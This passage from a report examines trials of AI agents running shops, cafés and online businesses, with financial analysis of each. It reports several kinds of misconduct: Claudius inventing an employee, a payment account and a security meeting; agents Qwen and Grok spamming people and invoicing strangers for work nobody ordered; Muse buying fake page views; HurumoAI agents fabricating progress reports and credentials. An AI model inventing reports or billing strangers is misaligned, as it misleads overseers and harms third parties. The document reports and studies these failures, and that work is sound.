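
Claudius lost money largely because it went along with customers too readily. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold many at a loss. According to Anthropic, buying the cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.

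Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, which others then used to get their own prices reduced. It gave away a bag of chips and even a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, which would cut the profit on a drink that costs the shop $2 and sells for $3 from $1 to 25 cents. When one employee said that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

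Claudius also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that stocked it for free, even after a customer pointed this out. For a while it told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

It did some things well. It quickly found suppliers for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, took up a suggestion to sell unusual items by pre-order, and refused requests for help making harmful substances.

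On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in The Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. After noticing that the date was April 1, it recorded a meeting with security that had never taken place. According to its notes, it was told there that it had been made to think it was human as an April Fool's joke. It then went back to work.

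Anthropic doesn't know what started this episode or why it stopped. It resembles the breakdowns in the original Vending-Bench. A human colleague's correction made things worse at first, which suggests that occasional messages may not be enough to supervise an agent.

Anthropic concluded it wouldn't hire Claudius to run an office vending business. But it thought better tools and instructions could fix many of the failures, and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon". It reasoned that an AI manager doesn't have to be perfect, since in some cases it only has to match human performance at a lower cost. Anthropic sells the model, so it had a reason to be optimistic.

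### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs changed many things at once in the second phase. They ran Claudius on newer models and gave it software for tracking customers, orders and deliveries. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, compare suppliers with a web browser, set itself reminders, and take payment before it ordered anything.

Anthropic considers the rule about checking prices and delivery times one of the most useful changes. It led Claudius to quote higher prices and longer waits than in the first phase, but both were more realistic.

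The business opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. It also added another agent, Clothius, which designed custom clothing and other merchandise. Many of these products made a decent profit, and the most popular was an Anthropic stress ball. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and no longer had to pay others to do the lettering.

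By the end of the phase, weeks with a negative profit margin had nearly disappeared across the combined locations. This improvement came without a model trained specifically to run shops. Still, Anthropic wrote that the business couldn't reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

After all costs, profit was probably lower than the published figure. The machines were in Anthropic's offices, where people from Anthropic and Andon Labs kept them stocked, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it charged the business for space, labor or the computing needed to run the AI. An independent operator would have to pay for all of these.

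Claudius also had no way to pay for anything itself, so it had to check with a human before every purchase, which makes the human an approver on the five-level scale of autonomy. Anthropic didn't publish how many purchases people refused or changed. Those figures would help show how much of the improvement was due to human oversight.

### Whether the AI chief executive helped

The second phase also gave Claudius a boss, an AI chief executive agent called Seymour Cash. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and demanded progress reports. It said that all financial decisions needed its approval and that no item should have a margin below 50%. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but these changes don't by themselves show that it made the business profitable.

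The other figures make this unlikely. Seymour Cash refused over 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many, or nearly nine in ten. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund can cost a shop far more than a discount because the shop gives up the entire price.

Suppose the shop's usual item sells for $12, so a 25% discount costs it $3 and a refund costs it $12. These invented figures show how a large fall in discounts could leave the shop worse off:

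| | Before | After | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 | 20 | $300 | $60 |
| Refunds | 20 | 60 | $240 | $720 |
| Total | | | $540 | $780 |

In this example, the change loses money if the shop started with more than ten refunds for every 100 discounts. Anthropic published only the percentage changes, so the real shop could have started above or below that ratio.

Seymour Cash's job was to impose financial discipline, but it wasn't very disciplined either. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that it had spent the night exchanging messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence". It also made a small arithmetic error in one report, which gave revenue of $2,649.20 toward a target of $15,000 and put the remainder at $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80.

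Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite its chief executive. It points out that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. A chief executive as gullible as the manager it oversees isn't much of a check. Clothius seems to have been more useful because it had a separate job.

The agents' prompts also improved during this period, and employees grew tired of pressing for deals, so the shop's results don't show what effect the chief executive, Seymour Cash, had. Anthropic could have measured this by switching the agent on and off in randomly chosen weeks and comparing profits.

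### Mistakes that remained, and the newsroom trial

Claudius remained easy to fool. Employees had to stop the illegal onion contract and the offer of a wage below the legal minimum. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius also proposed messaging the unidentified thieves to demand payment. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price.

During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, somebody claimed without evidence that a whole section of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this. The name then became "Big Mihir", after an employee called Mihir, and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. The project's human overseers had to reverse the decision.

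Anthropic thinks many of these problems come from training models to be helpful. The agents made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. They still needed "a great deal of human support" to stack shelves and to get them out of trouble with customers.

Anthropic then let *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom try both versions of the system. The agent's job there included ordering goods, setting prices and making a profit, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Reporters persuaded it to give away its entire inventory, and it went bankrupt. Slashdot's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the free goods included a PlayStation 5.

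The newsroom was an unusually hostile place to run a shop, because the reporters were there to test the agent and a spectacular failure made a better story than a well-run shop. However, even a few dishonest customers can get a shop into trouble. If it makes $2 on an ordinary sale, one customer who talks it out of a $500 game console wipes out the profit from 250 sales. The trial also casts doubt on how much of the improvement at Anthropic's offices would have lasted with new customers, since the staff there had partly stopped trying to get discounts.

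### How Luna opened a shop

A few months later, Andon Labs wrote in its launch post for Andon Market that running vending machines was now too easy for the best models, according to Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. That claim was generous given the results of the newsroom trial, but a shop would be harder to run.

Andon Market opened on April 10, 2026, in Cow Hollow, an expensive San Francisco neighborhood. Andon Labs obtained the permits, and its founders say Luna did much of the rest. Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, and commissioned a mural. According to bzh.life, it found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also applied for credit and could watch the shop through security cameras.

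Luna advertised jobs and interviewed the applicants, but didn't always tell them it was an AI. When one applicant remarked that the interviewer's camera was off, Luna answered that it had no face because it was an AI. It offered two workers $22 an hour and a third, Felix Johnson, $24 because he had more experience, all without health benefits, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), which carries a *New York Times* report.

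The shop had obvious problems within two weeks. Luna kept ordering scented candles. It bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. The smiley face on some of the shop's branded clothing was printed so badly that it looked like a plain circle. Luna didn't schedule enough staff for the busy weekend hours until its human colleagues pointed this out, and it once botched the schedule so badly that the shop closed for three days.

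Some of the shop's problems came from the founders rather than Luna. They left off the price tags so that customers would have to talk to Luna, which meant picking up a telephone receiver to learn that a mug cost $28. Customers also had to pay through Luna. When SFGate's reporter tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna said that the shop didn't sell lollipops. A profit-seeking owner would have let the clerk standing there take the money, but he wasn't allowed to.

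### How Luna managed its staff

People played a large part in dismissing the worker who was often late, even though Luna announced the decision. Luna had given the worker warnings and extra training for months. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the attendance policy it had forgotten and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to Stan. Petersson said that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

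One clerk told the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, "It's almost like I'm running the store." He described Luna as an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignored its instructions to check something in the back, because that would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also kept mistaking an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. Even so, he called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

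Andon Labs, the workers' formal employer, says that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgment. If Luna cancels a shift, people at the company sort out the pay. These protections are sensible for people taking part in an experiment, but they also mean that humans do part of the personnel work and that Luna's scheduling mistakes may cost the shop less than they would cost an ordinary employer.

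### Andon Market's accounts

Luna predicted it would make a profit within three months. The founders thought this unlikely but hoped better models would make the shop profitable during the lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. By late April the shop had lost about $13,000. As of August it had made sales but no profit, and in September screens in the shop showed $60,000 left of the original $100,000.

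These figures almost certainly leave out some costs. If the April loss and the September balance are for the same account, the shop lost about $27,000 in the four and a half months between them, or $6,000 a month, which is less than the rent alone. Rent and two full-time wages would come to about $16,300 a month, as worked out below, so the shop would have needed about $10,300 a month in gross profit to lose only $6,000. At a 35% gross margin, that would require sales of more than $29,000 a month.

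Sales like those seem unlikely, because the shop's revenue was well below the cost of running its AI model. The clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that two customers came in during the first hour of his shift and neither bought anything. It seems much more likely that Andon Labs pays some of the bills from another account.

The shop's starting money of $100,000 could not keep it going for long without a profit. Rent of $7,500 a month would use that up in just over 13 months of a 36-month lease, even if the shop spent nothing on wages or stock.

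### What the shop would have to sell

To break even on rent and wages, the shop's gross profit has to equal those two costs:

monthly sales needed = (rent + wages) ÷ gross margin

The calculation assumes two full-time clerks, one paid $24 an hour and the other $22, who each work 40 hours a week. Their wages come to about $8,000 a month. Payroll taxes and similar charges might add 10%, bringing the total to $8,800, or $16,300 with rent. At a gross margin of 35%, the shop needs sales of about $46,500 a month, or $1,550 a day, to cover these costs.

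The answer depends on the staffing and the margin. The table also shows a cheaper arrangement, with one clerk working eight hours a day at an average of $23 an hour and a 50% margin, meaning everything sells for twice what it cost.

| Costs to cover | Monthly cost | Sales at a 30% margin | At 35% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent only | $7,500 | $25,000 | $21,400 | $15,000 |
| Rent and one clerk on duty | $13,600 | $45,200 | $38,800 | $27,100 |
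| Rent and two full-time clerks | $16,300 | $54,200 | $46,500 | $32,500 |

Luna's estimate of $500 a day matches only one figure in the table, the $15,000 for a shop with a 50% margin and no wages. Perhaps Luna counted only the costs that came out of its own account.

If the average customer spends $25, sales of $46,500 require 62 purchases a day, or nearly eight an hour in an eight-hour day. A popular gift shop on a busy street might manage that. Andon Market sells far less, and it would also have to pay for inference, electricity, insurance and card fees. Closing for three days in a month would remove a tenth of its selling time while the rent stayed the same.

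### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm on April 18, 2026, eight days after the San Francisco shop. The company told the agent, Mona, to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details and ask for any new tools it needed. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, secured permits for handling food and for outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

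About 30 people applied to be baristas, including some with PhDs. Mona hired for coffee-making skill and chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who had four years' experience. Mona's preparations were more impressive than most of what Luna did before opening, because official forms and food rules leave little room for improvisation.

Ordering went much worse. Mona bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff explained this, it suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded. To deal with fresh tomatoes spoiling, it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches, according to Andon Labs' account, quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them.

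Bread was a daily problem for Mona, which sometimes ordered far too much and on other days missed the bakery's deadline, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, which made Mona forget old orders. A conventional stock system would have prevented at least some of these mistakes, much as showing Claudius the cost of each item made it less likely to sell at a loss.

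Grzelczak nevertheless called Mona a surprisingly good boss and said the café was nicer than others where he had worked, according to Dagens PS's *Stockholms-fiket som drivs av AI-Mona*. Staff could speak freely and add their own items to the menu. But Mona often messaged them outside working hours, which is frowned on in Swedish workplaces.

By June, Andon Labs had replaced Google's Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Grzelczak noticed that the new Mona counted supplies down to the box and asked whether anyone had tried to sell cinnamon buns to a particular table. But Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked for a cinnamon bun, Mona hadn't ordered any, and most of the menu was unavailable. Mona had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. It arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had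 no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes.

A woman from Andon Labs who lived nearby looked after the cash register and dealt with technical problems. She rarely came, so the café seems to have had less human help with daily decisions than Project Vend, where people checked every purchase.

### How the café lost its customers

The café spent its money quickly. By May it had taken more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left of just over $21,000. Much of that sum had gone on one-time setup costs. In June a screen on the wall showed 18,486 kronor (about $1,700) left of 300,000 kronor (about $28,000, by Nextgov/FCW's conversion).

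The two starting sums differ by about $7,000. If Andon Labs added that much between the reports, the café lost about $10,000 within weeks. If the difference instead came from exchange rates or rounding, the loss was closer to $3,000. Either way, 18,486 kronor could hardly have kept a loss-making café open until November. Andon Labs presumably put in more money, and an independent café without that support would probably have closed.

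At first the café attracted 50 to 80 curious customers a day, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. The sales reported in May work out to about $250 a day, or $3 to $5 per customer, roughly the price of a coffee. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that by November the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in. Ten purchases at 60 kronor each would bring in 600 kronor, less than a Stockholm barista normally earns in a full day.

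Some of the fall must be due to the novelty wearing off, but Mona also gave people less reason to come. In the summer it had noticed that staff were throwing away unsold pastries, and it stopped ordering pastries and fresh food. The only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), barista Rubel Ali said that office workers and families came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, some saying they wouldn't return.

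Mona was trying to eliminate waste, which is the wrong goal for a café. A well-run café throws some buns away, because a missed sale can lose more money than an unsold bun. Suppose a bun costs 15 kronor and sells for 40. Ordering one more pays off on average if the chance of selling it is above 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%. If a customer who can't get a bun also doesn't buy a coffee that would have earned 20 kronor, the required chance falls to 15 ÷ 60, or 25%.

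Waste is also easier for an agent to detect than missed sales. Each discarded bun can appear in the stock records, but a family that walks out leaves no record unless a barista mentions it. The agents in the AutoVend simulation had the same problem. A human manager at the counter at lunchtime would have noticed the lost sales within a day or two. Mona apparently kept the policy for months, even with a newer OpenAI model.

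### Publicity and the missing human manager

Both businesses received far more free advertising than a new shop can expect. Andon Market appeared on the front page of *The New York Times*, according to its home page. Luna gave one customer a free sweatshirt in return for a YouTube video, although it refused an NBC News reporter who tried to get a candle the same way, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. Thirteen days after opening, Luna wrote that novelty wouldn't sustain a three-year lease. The early sales are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary AI-run shop would make, and the café's later sales are probably a better guide.

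The organizers also have something to gain. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes Andon Market as a shop with no clear purpose except marketing the startup behind it. Andon Labs says the shop isn't a commercial venture, but in September the company announced Pion, a version of its platform that lets other people hand their businesses over to agents.

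This interest doesn't necessarily make the reported results too favorable. Andon Labs and Anthropic have both described embarrassing failures in detail, and a funny failure can bring as much publicity as a success. The account balances are limited evidence but fairly trustworthy, because visiting reporters could read them on screens in both businesses. Claims about how little people helped are harder to check, because they depend on message logs that only the organizers have.

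The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody has given a human manager the same premises, money and staff, so the losses alone can't show that Luna is a worse manager than a person. Closing a shop for three days because of a muddled schedule is much stronger evidence of bad management, as is a café that stops selling food, because an experienced manager would rarely let either happen.

Andon Labs could compare Luna and Mona with experienced human managers without the expense of opening a second shop. It could show the managers the information that the AI had before each large order and ask what they would have bought. The baristas and clerks could then judge the managers' choices and the AI's without knowing which were which.

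## AI agents and very small companies earning money online

An AI agent running an online business has difficulty finding customers because, unlike a shop or café, a website doesn't attract passers-by. The business should otherwise be easier to run, since it has no rent to pay or food to order. In trials published in 2026, agents quickly built things to sell but found almost no buyers. Where online businesses run with AI have earned money, a human has usually brought in the customers or chosen the product.

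### Seven agents with $300 each

In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the research group Bottleneck Labs describes giving seven leading models $300 each and telling them, "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Each agent had 72 hours, its own unlocked Mac mini, a bank account, an email address, web browsing tools and an account with the payment company Stripe. The agents chose their own businesses.

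None of them earned anything. The exact cost of the computing comes from a German trade site, in etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026).

| All seven agents together | |
|---|---|
| Starting cash | $2,100.00 |
| Cash left after 72 hours | $1,740.20 |
| Spent from the bank accounts | $359.80 |
| Inference cost | $2,833.35 |
| Total loss | $3,193.15 |
| Revenue | $0 |
| Emails sent | 2,797 |
| Genuine visitors | 11 |

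The revenue figure leaves out $5 that the model Grok 4.5 paid itself. Inference made up 89% of the loss. Inference cost about $405 per agent, more than the $300 each one had available to invest, so an agent that doubled its money in three days would still have lost money once inference was counted.

Most of the ideas were plausible but ordinary. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of software projects, Grok 4.5 and Muse 1.2 offered help with résumés, and GPT-5.6 Sol offered to fix a company's web page within 48 hours. Qwen's one small success was persuading a developer to recommend its service publicly in return for a free review.

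Qwen and Grok soon began sending spam. Grok collected hundreds of job seekers' email addresses from a public hiring thread, and one recipient complained of getting about three emails a day. When email services limited how much the two agents could send, both invoiced strangers for work nobody had ordered. Qwen sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350, and Grok's invoices totaled $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after people complained, and canceled every invoice.

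According to its reasoning log, Qwen considered whether sending an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then decided it was a legitimate way to sell. Agents in the vending simulations also lied to suppliers, but Qwen's invoices went to real people, one of whom might have paid by mistake. That would have made Qwen the top earner in the trial, which is a good reason to check where revenue came from before ranking agents by it.

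Muse also failed, but less dramatically. According to etailment, it ordered 6,000 fake page views through a free trial offer and then did nothing for more than 40 hours.

### One agent with an existing app

Bottleneck Labs had already run an easier test by giving an agent a working business. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the agent took over GutCheck, a simple iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had 24 hours and $350 to make the app grow, and finished with 66 users, $250.50 and no new revenue.

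The agent began sensibly by checking the app's cash, users and subscriptions. It found that several parts of the software needed work but concluded that its time would be better spent finding users. It then spent most of the day failing to reach any. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt because they block automated visitors, and login errors kept it from buying ads from Apple and Meta.

The agent did find one decent way around this. It emailed the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome and asked if it could promote the app there. He said yes, and when the group's website blocked the agent, he agreed to post the message himself.

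As the deadline approached, the agent sent a lot of unwanted email to people who had tested the app. It also paid for a campaign of 50 testers, designed to raise user numbers and encourage the testers to buy the product. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, and in the end made the app free.

Bottleneck Labs puts the total loss at $447. The tester campaign cost $99.50, which is how much the cash balance fell. The other $347.50 presumably went to inference, since the agent read about 321 million tokens in one day. On those figures, each of the five extra users cost about $89.

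### Why the agents found so few customers

The seven businesses' lack of sales is weak evidence about their products and much stronger evidence that the agents couldn't attract attention. Bottleneck Labs found only 11 genuine visitors across all seven businesses. If 2% of visitors to a new site buy something, the chance of at least one sale from 11 visitors is 1 − 0.98¹¹, or about 20%, and it takes about 114 visitors to raise the chance to 90%. According to etailment, GPT-5.6 Sol spent $58 on advertising and counted 48 visitors, but most of them were probably bots, given Bottleneck Labs' count.

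Some of this happened because the accounts were new. Email services treat addresses with no history as suspect, and many websites are designed partly to keep out automated posters. A human founder could have passed most of the bot checks in seconds. The 24-hour trial's own equipment was also faulty. The bank's card-issuing system was broken, which Bottleneck Labs hadn't adequately tested for, and the Mac ran out of memory, freezing the agent's work for three hours.

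A fair test may not need to remove all of these obstacles. A broken card system is bad luck, but any agent that tries to sell online will run into sites that try to keep bots out. Some barriers are legal. Meow, the banking service in both trials, lets an agent open and operate an account, but Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* explains that US law requires the account holder to be a human or a verified company. It might be best for a human to open and verify every account before the test, then leave the agent to use them.

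The 72-hour deadline only partly excuses the agents' results. Few human founders would make a sale in three days starting from nothing, but Bottleneck Labs found that almost every agent chose to sleep for most of that time. Some waiting is reasonable, because people take time to answer email, though a human founder would probably use the time to try a second idea.

The deadline seems to have affected how the agent behaved in the 24-hour trial. It first offered a year's subscription for $4.99, a sensible discount for people who already knew the app, but abandoned the offer within hours. An owner who expected to be in business the next month would have had a reason to wait and see whether the offer worked.

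0dev's *GPT 5.6 Sol Fails to Autonomously Run a Business in 24-Hour Experiment* notes that the prompt also pushed the agent hard toward short-term growth. The app's agent was told to "grow this business", and hiring testers fits that wording. But the seven agents were supposed to make money, so their prompt can't explain why Muse faked 6,000 page views, which earn nothing. It also can't explain why only Qwen and Grok sent invoices to strangers, since all seven models had the same instruction.

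Andon Labs' December trial, Make Me a Million-Bench, is a useful comparison because it lasted almost as long but used newer models and banned unsolicited sales messages. The agents made only 12 sales, but these show that agents can find customers in three days without spam.

Those customers were expensive. Andon Labs lists the results of each business, and these five made 11 of the 12 sales:

| Business | Sales | Loss |
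|---|---|---|
| Santa Picked Up | 4 | $177 |
| Rescheck Desk | 4 | $134 |
| Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | $503 |
| Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | $104 |
| Tacky & Bright | 0 | $95 |

The five businesses lost an average of $203 each, more than twice the average loss of GPT-6.2 Astra's businesses, which sold nothing and spent only $65 each on advertising, according to Faisal. Together the five lost about $92 for every sale. A new business often pays more to win its first customers than they spend, so these losses aren't necessarily a sign of bad management. It matters more whether the cost of winning a customer falls as the agent learns which ads work, and 77 hours is too short to tell.

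### Longer trials, and whose customers they were

Most of the longer trials come from hobbyists, who publish their own figures. *I gave my AI agent $50*, a post on a site for independent software makers, has the best result. It reports that an agent called Earendel, challenged to turn $50 into the $750 needed to buy a computer, succeeded within a few weeks.

On the first day, Earendel wrote a set of prompts for chatbots, designed a cover and put the set online as a free download with optional payment. People downloaded it 43 times, and one person paid $3.55. The next day the human wrote about the experiment on Reddit, and more than 200,000 people saw the post. Downloads rose to 156, and eight people paid.

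The agent made the product and the sales were real, but the customers came because a person told a good story about an AI trying to buy its own computer. Some of them were probably tipping the agent, since the product was free. The tenth person to tell that story would get far less attention, so the result is weak evidence of what an ordinary agent could earn.

A longer deadline doesn't help an agent that can't take payments. Wren Collective, an agent with 12 months to support itself, reported in its first weeks that it had no revenue and that one of its options was to wait for its human operator to "unblock the revenue tools". In *Day 2*, Dev describes telling three agents to build a million-dollar startup in only seven days. By the second day, they had spent $83 and earned nothing.

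Many of these agents sell similar products. Earendel sells prompts, Wren Collective sells a £5.99 manual about running AI agents, and an agent called Jack Mini sells a $29 guide to running a business with an AI agent. A language model can write these products easily, and people who come to watch an AI make money are likely to be interested in them. But demand for the guides depends on people believing that the method works, and the main evidence that it works is sales of the guides.

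### HurumoAI and its invented reports

In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a startup staffed almost entirely by AI agents, and documented it on his podcast. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how Ratliff shared the job of chief executive with an agent called Kyle, while other agents ran technology, marketing and human resources. The main aim was to create an app. By May 2026 the app had some users, but the company hadn't made any money.

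HurumoAI tested AI staff under a human founder, Ratliff, so its results reflect his decisions as well as the agents'. It still helps show what managing such staff is like. The head of technology once reported that the app's performance on phones had improved by 40%, although nobody had done any development work. Kyle claimed to have a Stanford degree and said that the company had raised a seven-figure investment.

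Ratliff estimated that the agents had made up 10% of what they told him. Most decisions depend on several reports. If a decision depends on five, and each has an independent 10% chance of being false, there is a 41% chance that at least one is false (1 − 0.9⁵). The real situation was probably worse, because anything an agent invented stayed in its memory and the agent later recalled it as true.

The agents could also waste money by mistaking a joke for an instruction. When Ratliff joked about a company offsite, they exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using $30 of computing before he stopped them. If he hadn't intervened, they might have booked something.

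He also hired a human intern, and the marketing agent, Megan, supervised her. The agents forgot about tasks they had given her. Megan dismissed her by voicemail, then messaged her as if she still worked there. Luna, at the San Francisco shop, forgot its own attendance policy but kept track of who its employees were.

### Which revenue claims hold up

Several online businesses claim to earn money under AI management. Assessing these claims takes more than a revenue figure. It helps to know whether anyone has published full accounts, and whether the AI or a person had the idea, found the customers and did the work.

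Jack Mini's *How to Run a Business With an AI Agent* describes its author as an AI chief executive, and says that the agent's human partner, Alex Mikaloff, set up the infrastructure and "holds final approval authority". Product Hunt's listing, *Jack Mini*, nevertheless says that the setup works "unsupervised". Both could be accurate if Mikaloff rarely uses his authority, but only a log of his decisions could show that. The listing also advertises a public revenue dashboard, which is of some use, but revenue doesn't show what the computing cost or how many hours Mikaloff worked.

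Polsia is a platform where an AI agent runs other people's companies. It has a single human founder, Ben Broca. Every night the agent reviews each company, decides what to build and does the work, then emails the owner in the morning. Polsia charges $50 a month plus 20% of each company's revenue. *Robot Money and the Financial System for AI* reports that Polsia launched in December 2025 and reached $3.5 million in annual recurring revenue (current subscription income projected over a year), with 4,000 companies on the platform.

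Andrew Warner, who writes the newsletter The Next New Thing, reported that most of the $1,411,332 Polsia had earned at the time came from hopeful founders paying for the service. He described the revenue from customers of the founders' companies as "tiny".

The published prices allow a rough check. If all 4,000 companies pay the subscription, it brings in $2.4 million a year, leaving $1.1 million from other sources. If all of that came from Polsia's 20% share, the companies would have combined sales of $5.5 million a year, or about $115 a month each. After Polsia's share and the subscription, the average company would keep $42 a month, before any other expenses. The true average is probably lower, because founders also pay extra for advertising and coding.

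Some of the 4,000 companies may do well, since an average can hide a few successes. But Polsia can make money even if nearly all of them fail. Its revenue shows that people will pay for an AI to run a business, but it doesn't show that the AI can run one profitably.

How much the AI does at Polsia is also in dispute. A pseudonymous critic, not-chatgpt, alleges in *Investigation reveals AISLOP's $30M "autonomous AI" company is manually operated* that people run the platform by hand, that its revenue figures are misleading, and that staff can halt, delete or impersonate any company on it. The ability to halt a company proves little, since any careful operator would want it, but if staff regularly acted in a company's name, that would be serious for a business that sells autonomy.

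The table puts the cases side by side. A dash means that the published accounts don't settle the matter.

| Business | Published figures | Idea | Customers | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earendel | Early sales, from its owner | Human set the challenge, agent chose the product | Mostly the human's Reddit post | Agent |
| Jack Mini | Revenue dashboard | — | — | Agent, with human approval |
| Polsia itself | Revenue only | Human founder | — | Agents, though a critic disputes this |
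| Companies on Polsia | None for each company | — | Very few | Agents, with owners paying for extras |
| HurumoAI | No revenue | Human founder | Some users, none paying | Agents under a human |

None of the five has published accounts that would let an outsider calculate its profit after all costs. The agents score best on doing the work. Finding customers most clearly required a person, and the agents in the Bottleneck Labs trials also failed at it.

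### The one-person billion-dollar company

In 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear (The Irish Times, *No employees and prototypes within days*, 2026). In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted with 70% to 80% confidence that one would appear in 2026. Both men's companies sell tools that such a founder would use, so they have a reason to be optimistic.

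"Billion-dollar" normally refers to what a company is worth. According to Entrepreneur's *4 AI Prompts to Build a One-Person Business in 2026*, Maor Shlomo single-handedly built Base44, a service for building software with AI, reached a profit of $189,000 a month and sold it to the website company Wix for about $80 million after six months. That price was about 35 times its annual profit. At the same multiple, a company would need a profit of about $2.4 million a month to be worth $1 billion.

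Even Base44 wasn't quite a one-person company when it was sold in 2025. Entrepreneur says it had no employees, but press reports of the sale mentioned eight.

The best-known candidate in 2026 is Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online. *The New York Times* reported in April that its founder, Matthew Gallagher, had used AI to write the software, produce advertising and answer customers, and that the company expected sales of $1.8 billion for the year. Medvi could plausibly be worth $1 billion. With a 15% profit margin, it would make $270 million a year, and a buyer would have to pay only about four times that to value it at $1 billion.

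The "one-person" description is harder to defend, because Gallagher had hired his brother and other companies did much of the work. Two suppliers, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, provided the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and help with regulations, so each order depended on many people whom Medvi didn't employ. Even before AI, a founder could keep headcount low by paying contractors. AI has probably saved Gallagher a lot of money by letting him do without programmers, designers and support staff, but it hasn't replaced the doctors.

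Some smaller companies let AI make more of the decisions. Helena Gagern, who runs a fund for European startups, told The Irish Times about a company with no employees that already had a drug in animal tests. By her account, AI agents drove the choice of disease, the research and the design of the trial. If that is right, AI both came up with the idea and did the work, which isn't clearly true of any of the companies with real revenue. But Gagern didn't name the company, and she was repeating what its founder had told her. A drug at that stage also usually earns nothing for years.

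The same article describes two founders from Helsinki who are using an agent to manage the construction of a biotech laboratory. The agent buys the instruments, instructs the contractors and coordinates a budget of about $500,000, five times what Luna received. This is a real management job, but the founders had already done it twice and gave the agent what they had learned. The knowledge of which laboratory to build, and why anyone would pay for its results, also came from them.

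Founders who use many AI agents seem to be kept busy managing them. Inc. Russia, summarizing reporting on such startups, notes that founders still have to check the agents' work, correct mistakes and keep setting new tasks. In some cases automation has increased founders' workload by giving them more options to decide between. Such a company could reach $1 billion with its founder still making every important decision.

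The human founder probably also matters in these cases, because thousands of founders can buy the same models that Gallagher and Shlomo used, at the same price, and very few of them build anything comparable. The difference must come from something other than the AI, such as the founder's judgment, contacts, timing or luck. A test of whether an AI could do the founder's part would give the same agent to many owners who leave it alone, and count how many of the businesses succeed. Polsia, with 4,000 companies, could come close to running that experiment if it published each company's profits and recorded what the owners did.

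## Investment funds run by AI

An investment fund looks like the easiest business to hand to an AI agent. The work is digital, a small staff can manage hundreds of millions of dollars, and the agent can see within minutes how a trade is doing. Most of the online agents failed because they couldn't find buyers, but a busy market nearly always has someone willing to trade.

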